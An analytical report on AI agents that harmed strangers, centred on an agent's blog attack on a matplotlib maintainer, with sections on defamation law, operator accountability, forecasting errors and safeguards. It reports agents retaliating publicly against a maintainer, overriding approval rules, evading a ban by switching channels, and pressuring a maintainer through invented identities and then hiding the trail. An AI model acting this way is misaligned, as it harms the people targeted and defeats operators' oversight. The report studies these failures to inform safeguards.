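The merit rule avoids arguments about who wrote what and doesn't penalize contributors for being honest, but a maintainer has to read every submission to apply it. A ban lets the maintainer close a request after looking only at the account. Some good changes will be lost this way, but a project that gets more submissions than it can review will lose some anyway.

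*Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* gives another argument for a restriction, in this case on AI-written code from first-time contributors. If a newcomer hands the issue to a coding agent and submits the result, a maintainer who comments on it is "just indirectly prompting the llm yourself". The maintainer could run the same model directly and get the answer faster. The argument applies even more to an agent with no person behind it, and it explains why a correct pull request may be worth little. It is weaker when an agent finds a bug nobody had noticed, but MJ Rathbun's pull request only carried out Shambaugh's own idea.

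The maintainers' case for a ban is stronger for volunteer projects, at least while review time is scarce and newcomers need easy tasks. A project with paid reviewers and good automated tests risks less by judging each change on its merits.

### How a defamation claim would work

Shambaugh called the post about him defamatory in February, but in March he no longer thought it was libellous. His later view is probably right. American defamation law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm, which the law sometimes presumes. English law makes the defendant prove that the statement was true, but requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation.

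The distinction between fact and opinion would cause Shambaugh the most trouble. Calling someone insecure, or accusing him of protecting a "little fiefdom", is an insult that nobody could prove true or false. The charge of prejudice is an opinion about a decision that the agent described and linked to, so readers could read the thread and disagree. An opinion can lose protection if it implies false facts that readers can't check. The post comes closest to a false statement of fact when it describes what Shambaugh was thinking as he closed the request. A court might still read that as a guess about his motive, although the agent didn't present it as one.

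Publication is easy to show because the post was on a public blog and people read it, but it is harder to say who published it. An agent is not a legal person, so the claim would have to be against someone else, most obviously the operator, who set up the blog and ordered frequent posts but denies having read this one beforehand. A claimant could argue that starting a machine that publishes unread text about strangers is enough to make the operator the publisher. They could also argue that the operator left the post online after learning about it. American courts have sometimes held people liable for failing to remove a defamatory notice from property they control, though how far that extends to websites is less settled.

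The degree of fault a defamation claimant must prove depends on whether the claimant is a public figure. A private person usually has to show only that the defendant was careless. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the agent wrote about him, even though matplotlib has many users. Under the stricter test, an operator who never read the post could hardly have known it was false. Carelessness would be easier to show, because this operator discouraged the agent from asking questions and ran it with instructions not to hedge or stand down.

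Other possible defendants were less directly involved in the post. The company whose model wrote it didn't choose the subject, and the operator's habit of switching providers makes it hard to know which company that was. OpenClaw's developers wrote general-purpose software. Section 230, an American statute, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, which would help the blog's host. The law is unsettled on whether a model's developer can claim the same protection for text the model generates.

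Legal action has followed at least one of the episodes. Laura Mack has gone to court over her eviction, but her case concerns a promise about rent, not a false statement about her. The opinion Shambaugh gave in March would make it very hard for him to win a claim.

### Blaming the agent as a defence

Under California's AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defenses, such as disputing causation or arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

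If AB 316 applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, they could not defend themselves simply by saying that the agent had written the post by itself. The claimant would still have to prove a false statement of fact and the operator's fault. The operator's ignorance of the post could still matter to fault, which depends on what a careful person would have done. The law therefore helps someone with a good claim against a known operator, but does little for someone who can't find the operator or whose complaint is only that an agent was insulting and unfair.

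### Tracing an agent to its operator

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They identified 20 conditions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, turned each into a question, and applied the questions to OpenClaw, using the matplotlib affair as their main incident. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, several companies and individuals share responsibility for an agent, and no court can punish the agent itself.

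The count covers the ways responsibility can get lost, but it doesn't measure how serious each one is. Some of the paper's evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers write that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability across the whole chain. A licence can limit what users may claim from developers, but Shambaugh never agreed to this one. The researchers also write that events moved too fast for human oversight, but by Malik's chronology about five hours passed between the closure of the agent's request and its reply. They describe the agent's identity as "human-passing", but Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website said it was an agent.

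The agent was the only actor anyone could see, but a person had set it up and could have stopped it, so accountability was possible in principle. It failed because nobody could name that person. Shambaugh saw the affair in much the same way, and heise's *WTF* quotes him calling it a breakdown of "reputation, identity, and trust".

Manita and Amari propose that platforms verify agents' identities. A site like GitHub would mark automated accounts, let people report an "autonomous agent" as a separate category of problem, and support changes signed with a cryptographic identity. A signature shows that the same key approved two changes, so an agent could build a record and lose it by behaving badly. It doesn't show that a person holds the key, or who that person is, unless someone has checked. GitHub's terms already make the human who sets up an automated account responsible for it, but that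 rule does little for a target who can't learn the human's name.

Checking only accounts openly run by agents would miss those most likely to cause trouble. To catch them, a platform would have to verify everyone, including the many people who contribute to open source under pseudonyms, some because they don't want their employer to know or because their work could get them into trouble where they live. Wikipedia protects its editors' identities so strictly that an agent caused alarm there by naming its own operator.

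A platform could limit the damage by keeping operators' names private and releasing them only under a court order. American courts already handle similar requests in lawsuits against anonymous authors, and many require evidence of a plausible claim before they identify anyone. Under that test Shambaugh might not have learned the operator's name, because his claim was weak. The platform would also hold a list of real names that hackers would want to steal and governments might demand.

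Model providers could help trace operators, since they have their customers' account and payment records. This is harder when an operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and an operator who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

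## What the agents failed to foresee

Before an agent writes to a stranger, something has to settle whether the message is worth sending. Decision theory has a standard way to do this. List the reactions the message might get, multiply the probability of each by how good or bad it would be, and add up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(r | a, s) × U(a, r), summed over every reaction r

Here a is the action, such as sending an email, r is one possible reaction, and s is who the recipient believes is acting. P(r | a, s) is the probability of that reaction given the action and the apparent sender. U(a, r) is the value of the result, which is negative if it does harm. The agent should take the action with the highest expected value, EV, and sending nothing is always an option.

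*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, without the s, and illustrates it with a seller choosing a price. The buyer has a 60% chance of accepting $90, so that offer is worth $54 on average. The buyer has a 90% chance of accepting $80, so that offer is worth $72. A seller who considers only what happens if the buyer accepts will ask for $90, and is more likely to lose the sale than one who asks for $80.

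Nobody has shown that any of these agents calculated anything like this. The formula still helps identify what went wrong, because an agent can get each part of it wrong separately. A bad result alone doesn't prove a mistake, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. But the AI Village's agents drew more known objections than confirmed thanks at Christmas, which is a poor result even if nobody else minded.

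### Five errors

| Error | Effect on the formula | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction never considered | A term is missing from the sum | Claude Opus 4.5's Christmas email to Rob Pike |
| Odds that suit a human sender | P ignores s | Tom's conduct complaint on Wikipedia |
| Recipients' costs left out | U counts only the agent's goal | MJ Rathbun's pull request for a beginners' task |
| One message judged alone | a is one email instead of the whole campaign | The 300 emails about Robert Farlow's office move |
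| Only the first reply considered | r stops too early | MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh |

When an agent weighs the possible reactions to an action, leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, however bad it would be. In its log entries about Pike, Opus never mentioned that he might get angry. Language models may generally imagine too few reactions. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares how models and people expect others to respond when someone breaks a social norm, and reports that every model's answers varied significantly less than people's. Such a narrow range would miss unusual reactions.

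The odds also depend on who seems to be writing. A human contributor who complains of name-calling on Wikipedia can expect somebody to look into it. Tom asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing its complaint, which suggests it expected that one might, but an administrator closed its talk page instead. Henry Shevlin, however, liked the email he received partly because an AI had written it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) suggests that when a model acts for someone, people may excuse it from human duties or hold it to the norms more strictly. An agent therefore can't account for being an AI by assuming that everyone will respond a little more coldly.

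Some evidence suggests that when language models predict what a person will do, they rely more on what the person has said and done than on whom the person is dealing with. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a six-round game with each of five agents and decided in every round whether to cooperate. Each agent had instructions to show a different dominant personality trait. People cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one. Eight language models then tried to predict the decisions from the earlier rounds and the conversation, but their predictions hardly changed with the agent. All five partners were agents, so the experiment doesn't compare machine partners with human ones.

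Unlike the other errors, overlooking the burden on recipients can happen even when all of an agent's predictions are correct. MJ Rathbun measured the value of its pull request in microseconds saved and didn't count the reviewers' time or the lesson a newcomer would have lost. Rathbun later wrote that "performance improvements should be welcomed from anyone who can deliver them", which is true only if receiving them places no burden on anyone.

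An agent that judges each email alone can miss the risk of sending many. Suppose, for illustration, that each email has a 1% chance of causing a public complaint and that recipients react independently. The chance of at least one complaint passes 50% at the 69th email and reaches about 95% (1 − 0.99^300) by the 300th. If the agent asks only what will probably happen after each email, it would predict "no complaint" 300 times and be right 297 times on average.

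If each email is worth sending after allowing for its 1% risk, and the harms simply add up, then sending 300 is worth 300 times as much as sending one. Judging each message separately goes wrong when the agent treats the 1% risk as zero, which seldom matters for one email but usually does for 300. It also goes wrong when the harms don't simply add up, as with the repeated questions to Farlow's movers and Gaskell's repeated offers of an exclusive.

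Real recipients don't react independently. Well-known programmers read one another's posts, so one public complaint makes the next more likely. When recipients tend to react the same way, a campaign is more likely to cause no complaints, but any complaints tend to come together. The Village's autumn and Christmas campaigns fit this pattern fairly well, though made-up addresses also kept complaints down in the autumn.

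The attack on Shambaugh would have looked fairly safe to an agent that considered only the first reply, because Shambaugh answered gently in the thread. The harsher responses came from other maintainers, people who followed the links, and at least one project that changed its rules. Pham and colleagues' method partly addresses this problem, since it estimates an action's value both after the next reply and at the end of the conversation. But it covers only the parties to the conversation. On GitHub anyone can join in, and a reporter or rule-maker can react without ever writing to the agent.

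### What "Two Hours of War" records

In most of these cases, the only evidence of what the agent expected is what it did. *Two Hours of War* is a rare exception. Rathbun wrote it after publishing the attack, while waiting for Shambaugh's answer, and it ends with lists of lessons, obstacles and next steps.

These lists show that the agent did think about responses. Its next step was to "monitor if Scott responds or doubles down". It planned to consider appealing to matplotlib's maintainers "if the gatekeeping continues", keep contributing to open source, and document future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent never states that Shambaugh might give in, although the word "if" implies that the gatekeeping might stop.

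The agent listed only a few possible reactions, all of which would leave it free to carry on. It didn't mention a ban, a locked thread, or the chance that readers would side with Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer. It listed the other maintainers only as people who might overrule him, but they had taken part in the discussion that reserved the task for humans. Within hours they were explaining the rule to the agent and condemning its post.

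The agent also treats a public record only as an advantage. One of its lessons is that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior", but it doesn't seem to have considered that this post documented its own. The list headed "Obstacles" contains a command the computer couldn't find, a wrong link and a confusion between two folders. Software reports all three problems by itself, whereas the agent would learn that it had offended people only if it went back and read their replies.

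The post also shows more exactly how the agent misjudged the effect of being a machine. The agent argued that "math doesn't care who wrote it", but it also recorded as a lesson that some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their merit. So it knew its identity had mattered to Shambaugh, but it doesn't seem to have applied this to the readers of its blog. Many of them would also see a machine accusing a volunteer of prejudice and take his side for that reason.

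One lesson, "Fight back — Don't accept discrimination quietly", has nothing to do with consequences. If the agent valued fighting back for its own sake, it might have published even if it had accurately predicted the anger.

The post is limited evidence because a model's account of its reasons is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the act. The agent may also have written some of the content only to fill a section such as "Next Steps". If the operator ordered the attack, the lists show how the agent wrote up an order. They are still better evidence than an outsider's guess, because the agent wrote them before the crowd had shown it what it had missed.

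### What a quick apology proves

The agent apologised later the same day. In the copy of the apology kept by Longterm Wiki, the agent wrote that maintainers set limits because of "review burden, community goals, and trust", and concluded that "the right move is to ask for clarification — not to escalate". This could suggest that the model had already learned the norm before the incident.

But the agent could have found nearly all of this in the thread. Tim Hoffmann had explained the burden of review and the purpose of easy tasks, and Shambaugh had told the agent that it should have asked for an explanation first. The apology shows that the model could recognise and restate a norm after two people had explained it, but not that it could have produced the norm before it published the attack. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator also told it to act more professionally, possibly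 before the apology.

The speed of the apology proves very little, because a model can write an apology as quickly as an attack, while a person usually has to give up some pride to apologize promptly. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise things their setup doesn't let them do. MJ Rathbun, however, had the means to keep its promise to read project policies, provided it wrote the promise into its files.

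The agent's later conduct is better evidence. It mentioned on GitHub that it now had guidance against arguing with maintainers, so someone, perhaps the agent itself, had written the lesson down. Soon afterwards, SymPy turned away an agent using the same name, and no attack on SymPy's maintainers is known to have followed. This suggests that the written guidance changed the agent's behavior, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to foresee how people would react.

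### Explanations other than bad prediction

The agent may have been imitating people who write posts like this. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes human decisions as a kind of role-play. It models a person, Alice, by imagining a performer who predicts how Alice would probably behave, and that prediction becomes her behaviour. The theory is about people, but it borrows from the way language models work and describes them rather well. An agent that works this way predicts what an aggrieved contributor would write next, without having to predict what readers would do in response.

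The attack resembles a typical call-out post, with a named offender, a search through his record and an appeal to principle. The optimism about permanent records and a prompt apology are also typical of the genre. MJ Rathbun may not be the only agent to imitate familiar writing. *Misaligned PRs* (2026) quotes a comment on Shambaugh's blog, apparently by another bot, that adapts a line from the film *Braveheart*: "They may take our pull requests, but they'll never take… our freedom!"

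Imitation of training data explains the form of the post better than it explains the agent's decision to write it. The training data must contain many polite replies to closed pull requests, and most people whose code a project rejects don't publish anything, so something made an angry post more likely than a polite reply.

The agent's instructions are the obvious candidate explanation. Before the operator released the personality file, Shambaugh had guessed that the agent took the rejection as an attack on its identity and on its goal of being helpful. The file went further than that and included an instruction not to back down. In the formula, such an instruction lowers the value of accepting a refusal, so the agent might foresee the anger and publish anyway. This explanation is strong here, and the "Fight back" lesson supports it, but it can't account for the Village's agents, which were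 instructed to be kind, or for Farlow's dot, whose job was to arrange a move.

A person who publishes an attack risks losing friends or a job, while the agent risked very little. But even a lasting penalty could have influenced its choice only through its training or the text it was given. Binksmith, Jacobs and Farlow all had reputations or business at stake, and their agents still upset people. Having a known operator seems to make more difference once an agent has upset someone. Sage stopped its agents' emails by the day after Pike received one, while MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator left it running for six days.

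The operator may also have ordered the attack as a spectacle. *Two Hours of War* can't rule this out, because an agent under orders would have kept its blog the same way. But this doesn't explain the other cases, such as Farlow's, where he only wanted his office moved.

The remaining possibility is that the models could have predicted how people would react but didn't use that ability. This is the only explanation that could cover nearly all the cases. *Beyond Right and Wrong* offers some support, because it reports that models overestimate how often people intervene against norm-breakers. A model with that bias should have predicted trouble if asked. The study also found that models endorse more confrontational responses than people do, which is consistent with the attack on Shambaugh.

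### Whether models use what they can predict

Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others think or will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model's predictions are a poor guide to its actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) links this weakness to disproportionate and destructive actions by agents in its case studies, and adds that people often fail in the same way.

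*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured a closely related gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after stating that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

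GPT-5, added later, answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. A score below 50% means that the model was making a consistent mistake. It answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, then judged her as if she did. An agent could make a similar mistake by expecting a stranger to act as if they knew its intentions were good.

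Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three other models. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew raised its score on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and on judgment from 24.9% to 84.1%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised the same scores only to 68.9% and 27.1%. The model had the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it unless the prompt restated the specific fact. GPT-4o gained less from the reminder, scoring only 42.2% on judgment.

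*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what characters knew in 99.4% of the stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in 28.9%, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model on the same stories, so the exact size of the gap depends on how the test is run. Showing Llama worked examples raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%.

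Newer models may do better. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that recognise the need for a tool go on to use it. The gap between recognising the need and acting on it was about 43 percentage points in one version of a Qwen model and about 2 points in the version trained to reason first. But this was a test of tool use, and reasoning has helped less in predicting what people will do. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before it answers, scored only 58.8% on the questions about behaviour in *SimpleToM*.

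In these tests, a model answers questions about a character in a story, while an agent has to choose its own action. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a situation closer to the agent's. In its method, Foresee and Act, a model predicts what the other party will do and think next, and the agent can then revise its planned action. On a set of difficult role-played conversations, this improved results for most of the model combinations tested, by up to 18%.

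Pham and colleagues went further by predicting several possible replies at once. They trained a small model on simulated conversations, repeating each action 50 times from the same point to see how often each kind of reply occurred. In use, the agent proposes up to four actions. The small model estimates the likely replies to each action, their probabilities and their consequences, and the agent then chooses an action.

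In simulated negotiations with restaurants and building contractors, agents acting for customers scored 179.98 without these predictions and 272.82 with them, an improvement of about 52%. Having the agent list several options before choosing accounted for a little of the gain, raising the score to 195.46 on its own. The score fell to 243.85 when the researchers kept only the most likely reply to each action. Describing the replies in words also helped. In scenes adapted from film and television scripts, agents scored 0.72 for reaching their goals with the full predictions and 0.60 when they saw only the expected values.

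Agents choose better when they are given a prediction. The predictions came from a separate trained model, so the experiment can't show whether the agents lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. All the other parties were also language models, and Pham and colleagues say that nobody has tested the method with people.

The method would also probably miss the complaint in the 300-email example. If a reaction has a 1% chance, it won't appear in about 61% of samples of 50. Even when it does appear, the agent sees descriptions of only the two most likely replies, with the rest combined into a single probability. This design makes sense for negotiating a price, where the likely replies matter most, but with unsolicited email the rare reply may determine whether the campaign was a good idea.

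Some reactions are hard to predict no matter how carefully an agent tries. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of human games of Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it knew everyone's orders. When it knew only one player's orders, it was correct 20.8% of the time, and in the phases when units move and fight, it did no better than a rule that assumed the other players would do nothing.

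Asking the model to predict the others' behaviour as well raised the figure only from 20.8% to 22.9%. A related model also gave poor advice when it didn't know the other players' orders. As it compared more candidate moves, the predicted benefit of its top choice kept growing, but the real benefit did not. Choosing the option with the highest predicted benefit tends to favour the one the model has most overestimated. An agent that drafts ten emails and sends the one it expects people to like best could have the same problem.

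None of these experiments has a model predict how a real person will react to a message and then decide whether to send it. Such a test would distinguish between three explanations of the attack on Shambaugh. If the model predicted the anger and held back, it could have foreseen the anger before the attack but didn't try to. If it predicted the anger and published anyway, its instructions or goals were to blame. If it predicted that he would give in, it wasn't good enough at predicting how people react.

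### Approval, caps and clearer instructions

The table gives a judgement of whether each of three safeguards would have prevented the main harm in six of the cases.

| Case | A person approves each message | A cap on messages | A clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's post | Yes, unless the operator wanted it | No | Probably |
| The Village's email to Pike | Probably | Yes, at 50 per agent | Yes |
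| Farlow's dot | Yes, but he would have tired of it | Yes | Probably |
| Gaskell's release of journalists' emails | Yes, if the person read the logs | No | Perhaps |
| Olivia's rent extension | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Tom's Wikipedia articles | No | No | Doubtful |

Requiring human approval would have stopped the most cases, but the approver may also fail to foresee how people will react. Sage's staff, for example, misjudged how people would take the Christmas emails. Jacobs wanted Tom's articles on Wikipedia and was surprised that people were upset, so he would presumably have approved them. The approver needs to know how the recipients think, or at least have a rule based on their interests, such as Sage's later requirement that an unsolicited message be of substantial value to the recipient.

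A cap on the number of emails an agent can send is easy to impose and doesn't require the agent to understand people. Opus had 58 emails in its Sent folder before it wrote to Pike, so a limit of 50 would have prevented that email, though someone earlier on the list might have objected instead. A cap can't prevent harm that takes only one message, such as the attack on Shambaugh.

Instructions have only sometimes restrained agents. The Village's agents stopped emailing strangers when Binksmith told them to, but some switched to pull requests until he forbade those too. Tom knew about Wikipedia's approval rule but didn't follow it. One of Gaskell's fellow agents placed a catering order without the required approval.

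What the instruction asks for probably matters a good deal. MJ Rathbun's file had a general rule against being unpleasant, which failed. In *SimpleToM*, a general instruction to consider other people's minds barely helped, while giving the model a specific fact about one person helped a lot. An operator might therefore get better results by having the agent write down, before each message, what the recipient knows about the sender, how they will probably react and what the worst plausible reaction is. This is an inference from reading tests, and the Diplomacy results suggest it won't help when the reaction is unpredictable.

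Operators could also check the agents' forecasts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes that agents place explicit bets on what other agents will do next, so that a separate monitor can compare the bets with what happens. The same check would work for email. If the Village's agents had predicted how many people would thank them, operators could have seen from the first day's replies how far off the predictions were, long before Opus emailed Pike.

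Better prediction would not protect strangers from every agent, and Pham and colleagues warn that a model that can anticipate replies could also help an agent pressure or manipulate people. In AISI's test, the agent that used invented identities to pressure a maintainer edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone became suspicious, so it already had some idea of how people would react. With better foresight it might have succeeded. Approval and caps don't depend on the agent caring about the recipient, but software must enforce them in a way the agent can't get around.
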